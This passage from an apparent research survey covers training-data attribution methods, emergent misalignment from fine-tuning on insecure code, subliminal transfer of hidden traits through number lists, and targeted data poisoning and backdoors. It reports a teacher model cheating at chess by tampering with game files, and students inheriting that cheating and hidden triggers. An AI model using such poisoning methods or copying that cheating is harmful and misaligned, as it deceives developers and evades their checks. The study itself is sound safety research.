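Data attribution has the narrower aim of estimating how a trained model's answer would have changed if its training data had been slightly different. Simon and colleagues count it among the practical methods that theory has already helped produce.

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to leave it out and train again. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates this with four chairs that weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kilograms and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 centimetres tall. A straight line fitted to all four predicts that a 10-kilogram chair will be about 95 centimetres tall. Without the smallest chair, the prediction is 100 centimetres.

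Nobody can retrain a language model once for every example. In 2017 Koh and Liang adapted a tool from statistics, the influence function, that estimates the effect without retraining. Let L(θ) be the average loss over N examples, and suppose that training has found its only minimum, θ*. Now reduce the weight of example k by subtracting ε times its loss, ℓₖ, from L. Setting ε to 1/N would remove the example completely. At the new minimum, the slopes are all zero again:

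∇L(θ) − ε∇ℓₖ(θ) = 0

The position of the minimum depends on ε. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives:

H × dθ/dε = ∇ℓₖ(θ*), so dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ*)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how L curves in each direction. To estimate the effect of removing the example on some quantity m, such as the loss on a test question, one multiplies this rate of movement by 1/N and by the slopes of m:

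change in m ≈ (1/N) × ∇m(θ*) · H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ*)

The neural tangent kernel multiplies the slopes for two inputs directly. The influence function also accounts for curvature, so directions in which the loss is nearly flat count for more, because the weights can move easily along them.

The formula is a first-order estimate. It takes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight in the fit and scales it up to full removal. The estimate can be badly wrong even when the model is a straight line. For the smallest chair, it predicts a change of less than 0.1 centimetres, when the true change is nearly 5. That chair is so far from the others that the fitted line passes almost exactly through its point. The slope of its loss is therefore close to zero, and the line moves far from the point only after most of the chair's weight in the fit has been removed.

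In a large dataset, a single example rarely affects the result that much. With a hundred copies of each chair, the estimate for removing one small chair would be right to within about 1%. But the estimates for all hundred small chairs would still add up to less than 0.1 centimetres. When examples are similar, each can look unimportant because the others would have the same effect. Karthikeyan and Søgaard give the example of a classifier whose boundary hardly moves when one of two neighbouring examples is missing, but changes completely without both. This makes the estimates less useful for finding poisoned data, since an attacker can plant many similar examples.

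### When training runs disagree

Influence functions work well with a convex loss and plenty of data, but deep networks violate the assumptions behind them. A deep network's loss has no single minimum, developers rarely train until the slopes reach zero, and H often has flat or downward-curving directions, so its inverse may not exist. The usual repair is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiments, small changes to this constant altered the scores considerably. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) argue in *Under the Influence* that such repairs also change what the formula estimates, so it no longer corresponds to removing an example. Researchers also have to approximate H because it would have more than 8 million billion entries for a network with 92 million parameters.

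A more basic difficulty is that the true effect of an example can vary from one training run to the next. Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained small networks on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones and measured the effect of leaving out each image. Between networks with different random starting values, the correlation of these effects was only 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Between networks that differed only in the order of the data, it was 0.11. For influence functions, the two correlations were 0.02 and 0.07.

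The task was so easy that one image in 1,000 probably made little difference, so some of the disagreement may be noise around tiny effects. But *f-INE* (2025) also found that three common attribution methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changed. Consistency alone doesn't make a score useful either. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's tests, one simple score based on the angle between the slopes for two examples had correlations above 0.95 but was among the worst at detecting poisoned images.

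This limits what anyone can predict from data before training. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw from many possible models, with the dataset determining how likely each model is. On this view, attribution should measure how a change in the data alters the whole distribution of outcomes. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, but removing a neighbouring point changed the distribution most. Removing the neighbour moved the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with one another. An attribution method that reported only averages would have missed this. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that, under other assumptions, influence functions can approximate such changes in the distribution without a convex loss, which may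 explain why influence functions are useful for deep networks.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the randomness by studying one particular model. It fixes the model's starting values and the order of its data, so the outcome depends only on how much weight each example has. It then calculates every example's influence exactly, without using H. To do this, it goes back through the training run one step at a time, as backpropagation goes back through a network's layers, and adds up each example's effect on the final answer through each step. The result is still a first-order estimate of what removing examples would do, but it does not assume that training reached a minimum.

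### Attribution in language models

To test such a method, researchers remove random groups of examples, retrain the model without each group, and check whether the method's predictions rank the retrained models correctly by loss. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to follow instructions. When they removed a random 1% of the examples, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while two leading approximate methods did no better than guessing.

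*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.995 for the same exact calculation on a model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. Answering one question, such as why the model assigned a high probability to a certain token, normally requires one pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single pass can also compute a weighted combination of the answers to many questions. To reduce the computation, Chen and colleagues chose a few informative combinations and estimated the individual answers from those. With 100 passes for 500 questions, the rank correlation fell to 0.55.

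Methods that approximate the path of training with less computation have improved too. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, traced much of the error in these methods to formulas that assumed plain gradient descent. Nearly all modern models train with AdamW, a variant that keeps a running average of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Correcting the formulas for AdamW raised the rank correlation for GPT-2 from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example.

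| Source | Model and training | Change to the data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | Remove a random 1% of examples | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues, exact | 92 million parameters, fine-tuning | Remove a random 1% of examples | 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues, 100 passes for 500 questions | 92 million parameters, fine-tuning | Remove a random 1% of examples | 0.55 |
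| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2, continued pretraining | Leave one example out of one step | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | Leave one example out of one step | 0.28 to 0.67 |

For these particular runs, the exact results remove much of what makes training opaque, because they show how much each example contributed to a chosen answer. But the calculation needs a complete training run, so it explains an existing model and does not forecast what a new dataset will produce. For a large pretraining run, calculating this for one answer would take several times as much compute as the run itself. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard procedures do not. A simple remedy is to begin the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but this ignores whatever the model learned during those steps.

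The tests were also mild, because the researchers removed examples at random. An attacker would choose examples for their combined effect, and a method that scores well on random groups may not predict that effect. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, predictions for an image classifier also became less accurate when the share removed rose from 1% to 5% (the correlation dropped from 0.91 to 0.78), though predictions for the language model did not.

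Evidence about pretraining is much weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test with models like GPT-2. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text minus every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or could support a certain fact. If only the first model got a question right, the removed sentences had presumably taught it the answer, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

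Results varied widely for models trained on about 5 billion tokens. For the construction in "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", only 30% did, whereas a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best methods reached 35% on one collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia.

Some of the misses were reasonable, since "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model, about two thirds of the sentences ranked highest for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, such as Paris without France, and models may partly learn facts from such sentences. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the relevant Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. It also corrected some errors, which could not have been predicted from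 knowing which sentences state a fact. With Warsaw gone from the text, for example, a model could pick Prague as the Czech capital because a competing answer had disappeared.

A developer cannot decide what to change from a score alone, even an accurate one. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data mixture, and points out that an estimate for one change does not apply to the others. A document's value also depends on what the model has already learned, so text that was influential early in training may be redundant later. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering.

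Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues tried to remove the sources of toxic language from the training data of a model with 160 million parameters. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half the documents reduced it by a third, but made the model's perplexity 21% worse. The scores for whole documents did not separate toxic passages from common words or from odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual tokens, corrected for this and penalised the worst clusters during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency.

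Coalson and colleagues could trace toxicity because they had prompts that elicited it. Like attribution graphs, the method helps little against a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, because the poisoned examples may not stand out in scores calculated for ordinary prompts.

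## Training data whose effects a reader would not expect

Attribution starts after somebody has noticed a behaviour. In 2025 researchers reported two effects that hardly anyone would have thought to look for. One was emergent misalignment, which is a broad misbehaviour, and the other was subliminal learning, which is a hidden transfer of traits. Someone who read every training example would probably not have predicted either.

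### Insecure code and general malice

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with code that contains security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. Fine-tuning on two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code presented as educational, did not produce the effect.

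The educational control is the more informative one because its code was also insecure, so the flaws alone cannot explain the general misbehaviour. The misbehaviour also seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, for instance that it harms people who trust it.

Other narrow datasets have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, with eight answers to each of 168 prompts on other subjects. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

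Many models hardly change, however. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The Llama model has only 70 billion, so any size threshold probably depends on the data or on how researchers count misaligned answers. The study also found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task, but a developer has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

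The outcome also depends on the exact starting model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from different points in the pretraining of open language models. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same insecure code and measured how much this changed the probability of misaligned answers to general questions, such as one from a user who has had enough of their husband. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect reversed repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

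The usual measurements, pretraining loss and scores on common tests, looked stable throughout, but other simple tests fluctuated in the same way. In one, the model is given sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer is not 4. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. All this text came from the same randomly shuffled collection. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow mechanisms compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the links between insecure code and bad behaviour break and recover as a result, though they have not observed this directly.

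If the claims about the reversals are correct, no one could predict the effect of the insecure-code dataset from the dataset alone. Predicting it would also require the model checkpoint, and the model's published description might not be enough.

### Why the bad behaviour spreads

The insecure-code examples underspecify the rule a model should learn. They fit both "write insecure code" and "act maliciously", much as some sets of brackets fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule. It is unclear why models so often learn the broader rule. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts the proposed explanations into three groups.

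One explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of a malicious character, and fine-tuning strengthens it. The three models trained on medical, financial and sports data provide some support, though from a small sample. Researchers showed each model ten pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, all written by the medical model. Compared with the original model, each had shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of the ten pairs. The financial and sports models had therefore moved towards bad answers that neither had written, as expected if fine-tuning had strengthened the same character in all three.

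Researchers also steered the misaligned model by adding to its activations a direction that corresponds to honesty, which they had extracted from the original Llama model. The better of two methods reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 20.8%. Fine-tuning had evidently left the model's representation of honesty usable. But about half of the misaligned answers remained, so a single direction like this does not fully explain the misalignment.

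Another explanation is that the effect comes from the intent or context that the data imply. The educational control fits this explanation well. So do experiments in which each example is harmless on its own, such as biographical facts that together imply a particular person. Wen and colleagues put about a hundred generic facts about Hitler into a prompt, and the larger OLMo 3 model identified him about 90% of the time. A filter that checks examples one by one would flag none of these facts.

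The remaining explanation is that the training process may have an inductive bias toward broad misalignment. Soligo and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities, and the resulting model was misaligned only in a narrow domain. Ordinary training tends to find the broad solution even though this narrow one exists.

Studies have used different training set-ups, so nobody can yet test the three explanations against one another. They may be compatible. The implied intent could determine which data are dangerous, training could strengthen the malicious character, and the inductive bias could make this easier than learning a narrow exception. Researchers cannot yet use any of the explanations to predict how large the effect will be in a new model.

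### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, the training examples contain nothing objectionable, even when read together. Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a language model (the teacher) to love a certain animal, such as owls. They then asked it to continue short sequences of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model (the student) on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls far more often than before the fine-tuning.

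The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. Other language models could not find the trait in the lists when Cloud and colleagues asked them to.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical argument for why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. In simplified form, suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let g be the list of slopes of the model's output for some unrelated input, such as a request for numbers. The teacher's output for that input then differs from the student's by about g · d. A step of gradient descent that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by:

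student's step = learning rate × (g · d) × g

Multiplying this step by d shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

student's step · d = learning rate × (g · d)²

A square cannot be negative. Whatever the input, the student's step never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait.

A network with two weights, both starting at 0, can illustrate this. Suppose its output for number requests is w₁ + 2w₂ and its preference for owls is w₂. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises w₂ to 0.1, which also raises its output for number requests to 0.2. If a student with the same starting weights is trained only to output 0.2 for number requests, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that output, so w₁ ends at 0.04 and w₂ at 0.08. The student has acquired four fifths of the teacher's preference for owls from data about numbers. But if the student's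 output for number requests were w₁ − 2w₂, the same training would take w₂ to −0.08, lowering its preference for owls.

The argument explains why a shared starting point helps. It doesn't predict the effect's strength or explain why a model picks up a preference for cats more easily than one for dolphins. In 2026 researchers proposed several fuller explanations, and some of their claims contradict each other.

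### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most experiments on subliminal learning in open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap kind of fine-tuning. It freezes each table of original weights, W₀, and learns a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

B and A are narrow tables with far fewer entries than W₀, and α scales the correction. The rank r is the number of independent directions the correction can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank and found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8, and a love of eagles, owls or wolves at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, the transfer disappeared.

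Earlier experiments had found that subliminal learning peaked at a particular LoRA rank, but they used the same learning rate at every rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, since low ranks need larger values. The peak disappeared, and transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, the preference transferred strongly at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning, which rules out the claim that subliminal learning occurs only because of LoRA.

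The number of different lists mattered more than the amount of training. At the higher ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes through 25,800. Penalties that keep the weight changes small also strengthened the transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting the teacher's bias is a simple way to fit all the lists, whereas memorising them takes an increasingly complicated change as lists are added. If so, anything that favours simple solutions would also favour the hidden trait.

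The penalty that Soligo and colleagues used to keep misalignment narrow belongs to the same general family, so a setting that limits one unexpected effect may increase another. Nobody can declare a dataset safe without knowing how the developer will train on it.

Nief and colleagues showed that the effect can be fragile. They trained a student model to prefer wolves while its system prompt called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it named wolves in 97.9% of its answers. With the default prompt, which called it Qwen, it named them in only 0.9%, below the untrained model's 8.9%. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would have concluded that the data were harmless.

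### What the student learns

A more specific account comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, as in the honesty experiment above. Blank and colleagues calculated one for the teacher and one for the student:

teacher's vector = average activations with the trait prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt

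student's vector = average activations after fine-tuning − average activations before it

The teacher's and student's vectors became closely aligned during training. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they steered a model with the vector, without a trait prompt, students trained on its numbers acquired the trait. Undoing the change along the student's vector in the trained student removed over half of the new behaviour.

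A prediction from the theory also held. Blank and colleagues checked whether steering alone could make the untrained Qwen model prefer each of 16 animals. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those preferences transferred through number lists.

Blank and colleagues also argued that the transfer requires an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, as AdamW does, but Feng and colleagues obtained it with plain gradient descent once they had enough different lists. Blank and colleagues' claim that the effect cannot pass between different models has not held up either.

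Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, question whether students usually learn a vector. In their experiments, students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, even though their preferences changed at least as much in some cases. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since Hadley and Gultepe built their vectors from requests to talk about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the change that the trait prompt itself caused. However, Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector directly on numbers from a prompted teacher, and failed.

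### Meaning or noise

Hadley and Gultepe mainly wanted to know what links owls to particular numbers. A link could be meaningful. For example, a model with a preference for cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. A link could also be an accident of one network's weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links but add more accidental ones, which teacher and student would share. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama.

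Accidental links would explain why a shared starting point helps so much, and why shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect in several models. If the links are accidental, prompts about similar things need not leave similar traces in the numbers, but Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that they often do. They measured how each of 30 colours, cities or animals in a teacher's prompt changed the student's preference for all 30. A teacher prompted to love emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those, a trait from the same group did. Similar colours also tended to shift the teacher's choice of numbers in similar ways.

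Both results can be right if individual links are accidental but the model represents similar concepts in similar ways, so that emerald and green share many of these links. A developer who looks only for the teacher's own trait may miss the larger change.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out a related gap in most of these experiments. If a teacher model prefers owls and its student starts naming owls, the student may have acquired the preference or only the concept of owls.

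### Transfer between different models

The most general theory does not involve a network's weights at all. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an observed regularity in the probabilities that language models assign to text. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a response r, they write:

log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

Here ψ and φ turn pieces of text into lists of roughly 10,000 numbers. If the approximation holds, every possible instruction corresponds to a direction, and every training example points slightly towards or away from it. One can measure this without knowing ψ or φ, by checking how much the instruction changes the probability of the response:

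score = log Pr(r | s, p) − log Pr(r | p)

Most scores are close to zero, but small ones add up when they point the same way. Suppose each example pushes a model by 0.01 towards or away from a behaviour. The pushes from 10,000 random examples mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1. If all 10,000 push the same way, the total is 100.

Aden-Ali and colleagues used this to hide behaviours in real data. They took existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, scored each pair against an instruction to respond in Spanish, and kept the highest-scoring pairs without altering them. The original dataset contained no Spanish, yet a model trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish. The same selections also worked on models from other families, which suggests that the signal does not consist only of accidents in one network. Shetty (2026) adds in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory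 Behind Them* that the regularity is absent in an untrained network, develops during pretraining, and takes a similar form in different models.

Natural text can contain faint clues, so this does not settle whether plain numbers can carry a trait between models. In phantom transfer, a related attack that also works between models, people and language models can often spot subtle traces of the hidden preference in the text. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the cleaner test, with number lists, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used Pythia and OLMo, small open models whose starting weights, training text and text order they could vary separately. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median gain in probability among those students.

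| Models | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not the text | 37% | 2.1 |
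| OLMo | The text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

All these shares were far above chance, so transfer does not require a shared starting point. A shared starting point still helps a great deal in Pythia, though in OLMo sharing the text helped at least as much. The gains between different models are mostly small, and the strongest ones in Pythia came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text. The gradient argument can still explain why transfer is usually strongest between copies of one model.

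One such route may simply be how often each number appears in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues replaced those lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies. The random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The share of the signal that comes from the choice of numbers rather than their arrangement therefore varies between models.

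They also found that sending and receiving a trait are separate abilities that develop at different times in pretraining. Transfer between copies of the same Pythia checkpoint was weak for a long time and then rose sharply. Some checkpoints sent traits well as teachers but received them poorly as students. These results, like those of Wen and colleagues, mean that a test on one checkpoint is weak evidence of how another will behave.

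### Skills and conditional habits

A short instruction can produce a love of owls, so most of these experiments cannot show whether subliminal learning is limited to such traits. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) tested harder ones. The researchers created a small neural network with 420 random parameters, which turns four numbers into four others, and taught a language model to predict its outputs from 50,000 examples. This model, the teacher, then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions. The researchers removed every response that contained digits or words related to the task, and trained a student model on the rest.

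The student learned part of the random network's behaviour, explaining 38% of the variance in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. This network could not have appeared in pretraining, so the student cannot simply have strengthened a concept it already had. The result depended on training the student on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens at each position. A student trained only on the words the teacher had chosen learned to answer with four numbers but explained none of the variance.

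A more ordinary skill passed from teacher to student through the chosen words alone. A teacher model trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student model trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a comparable run, a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

These skills challenge the idea that students learn a single steering vector. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the best vector to add at one layer. For the random network, the vector matched the student on familiar inputs, but on inputs outside the training range it explained only 11% of the variance, compared with the student's 29%. For letter counting, the vector reached only 48.8%. A vector at one layer thus seems to describe simple preferences well but skills incompletely. The gradient argument is not limited to preferences, because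 it applies to any small change in the teacher's weights. It assumes that the student matches the teacher's outputs exactly, which may be why seeing the probabilities helped so much.

Conditional behaviours can transfer as well. One teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number lists, a student model answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none of the prompts containing a man's name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Neither the triggers nor the misbehaviour appeared in the training data, so filtering the text for them could not have prevented the transfer.

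### Forecasts before training

Bhalla and colleagues made good forecasts of how preference data would change a model on prompts like those in the data. Forecasting effects that spread beyond the data is harder. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a shortcut that takes about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning. They run the untrained model on the candidate data and average its activations at the last token of each example, which gives a vector h for every layer. Then they ask the model test questions while adding this vector to its activations:

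new activations = activations for the question + α × h

The rate at which the altered model shows a trait is the forecast. For one dataset with a hidden preference for pandas, the method predicted that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would name pandas 23.2% of the time. After actual fine-tuning the figure was 63.4%. That is a large underestimate, but a keyword search and a language model that judged the meaning of the examples both gave a risk of zero. Results for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, were mixed:

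| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right in three of the four cases and the size roughly right in two. It failed badly for New York City. Fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced the preference for that city even further, to 0.8%, so the fall was mostly a side effect of fine-tuning, which adding a vector does not reproduce.

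The choice of α is a more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as their forecast, but a developer who has not yet trained the model cannot know which value will give the most accurate forecast. The test was also easy in one respect, since every example in these datasets came from a biased source, while real datasets would mix such examples with ordinary ones.

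For training on insecure code, the method predicted that 44.9% of answers would be unsafe. The actual rate was 45.4%, up from 40.8%. But training on secure code raised the rate more, to 47.9%, so this agreement is not much evidence that the method can predict emergent misalignment.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) forecasts emergent misalignment by combining four measurements, all available before fine-tuning, into a probability that a particular kind of misbehaviour will appear. One is how strongly the dataset, whatever its topic, matches the kind of misbehaviour it fits best. This correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds that emerged. Another is how often the model already chooses misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, which was a weak signal. This weakness matters because the reversals that Wen and colleagues observed suggest a good forecast needs a reliable measure of the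 model's own susceptibility.

In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, steering gave the best predictions for preferences hidden in numbers. They added the change in activations caused by the teacher's prompt to the untrained student's activations and noted which answers became more likely. Across twelve settings, the correlation between these shifts and the changes after real training ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. Like the test by Blank and colleagues, this method requires the teacher's prompt, which someone who downloads a dataset usually doesn't have.

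### Predicting how one value affects others

Developers also train models on good values, and these can have unexpected effects too. Training a model to be more empathetic, for instance, can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied this on a large scale. They trained models on 49 values from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, one value at a time, and measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. If a model followed some other value in a share a of test dilemmas before training and in a larger share a′ afterwards, its score was:

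G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

A score of 0.5 means that training closed half of the remaining gap. If adherence fell, the researchers instead divided the change by a, the adherence before training, so a score of −1 means the model no longer followed the value at all.

They then tried to predict which pairs of values would have high scores. Comparing written descriptions of the values predicted almost nothing (a rank correlation of 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activations when it acted on each value gave 0.45 with the best methods. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while the effects of training can differ by direction. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, which might help a developer decide which combinations to test first but is far too low to replace the tests.

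The failure of the written descriptions matters because people judge whether a dataset is safe mostly by what its examples mean to a reader. In these experiments, the meaning a reader would describe was almost useless for predicting what else training would change.

### Recovering the hidden instruction

For some datasets, the model itself can reveal the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the observation that a prompted teacher's data are most probable under the prompt that produced them. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the system prompt fixed and looks for weights that make the data more likely. Hu and colleagues keep the weights fixed and look for a system prompt s that does so:

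loss(s) = average of −log Pr(response | query, s)

With unlimited, unfiltered data, this loss equals a constant plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities under the prompt s are from the teacher's. That measure is zero when s is the teacher's real prompt and, under mild conditions, only then.

Trying every possible prompt is infeasible, so a method called SALVE first uses gradient descent to find a string of 128 artificial tokens that correspond to no actual words. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model puts the tokens into ordinary language, one sentence at a time, and SALVE keeps the versions that best fit the data. On lists of numbers from teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. An earlier method based on the same idea got 17 right. None of seven other search methods, some of them variants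 of one another, recovered a prompt that named the right animal.

SALVE also detected the trait in datasets from which the student had failed to learn it. The student did learn the trait when Hu and colleagues changed how they trained it, in one case by updating only the table that turns tokens into numbers, so the information had been in the data. This makes SALVE more useful as a warning than a trial run of fine-tuning, which might use settings that hide the effect. But a positive result doesn't show that a given training run will produce the trait.

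The search for prompts also worked on selected human preference data, recovering descriptions of sycophancy and misalignment even when a different model had selected it. Its main limit is that it can only find traits a prompt can express. Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that made a model as good as their student models at predicting the random network or counting letters, so the search would probably miss skills like these.

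## Experiments in which planted training data changed a model

An attacker who has a few examples that reliably produce one useful effect does not need a theory of why training data have unexpected effects. Researchers have found many such examples.

### Kinds of poison

Untargeted poisoning makes a model worse in general, for example by swapping labels in a classifier's training set. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, cites work on label flipping from as early as 2012. But large networks tolerate a lot of random label noise, and a developer would probably notice a general fall in test scores.

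Targeted poisoning changes a model's behavior only on chosen inputs or a chosen task. In one experiment in *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), poisoned training data made models mention a certain country or year when they wrote poems, but not in other tasks. Anyone who asks such a model for a poem may see the effect, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

Poisoned training examples can be false or accurate, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used both kinds in *Homeopathic Learning*. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they added a white patch to pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7, an error obvious to anyone who looked. For a language model, they used requests to name a bird, each answered with a now-obsolete name from an 1838 book. Every answer is a real historical name, yet a model fine-tuned on them can start to answer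 unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century.

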